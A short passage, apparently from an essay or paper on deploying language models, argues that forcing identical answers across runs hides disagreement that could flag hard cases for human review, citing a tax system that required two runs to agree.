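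Forcing the same answer each time also removes a useful warning. When runs disagree, the case may be difficult for the model, and the system can pass it to a person. Jurayj and colleagues did something similar when they required two runs of their tax system to agree. With saved answers or batch-independent software at temperature zero, the system gives the same confident recommendation every time, even in a case the model could almost have decided the other way.
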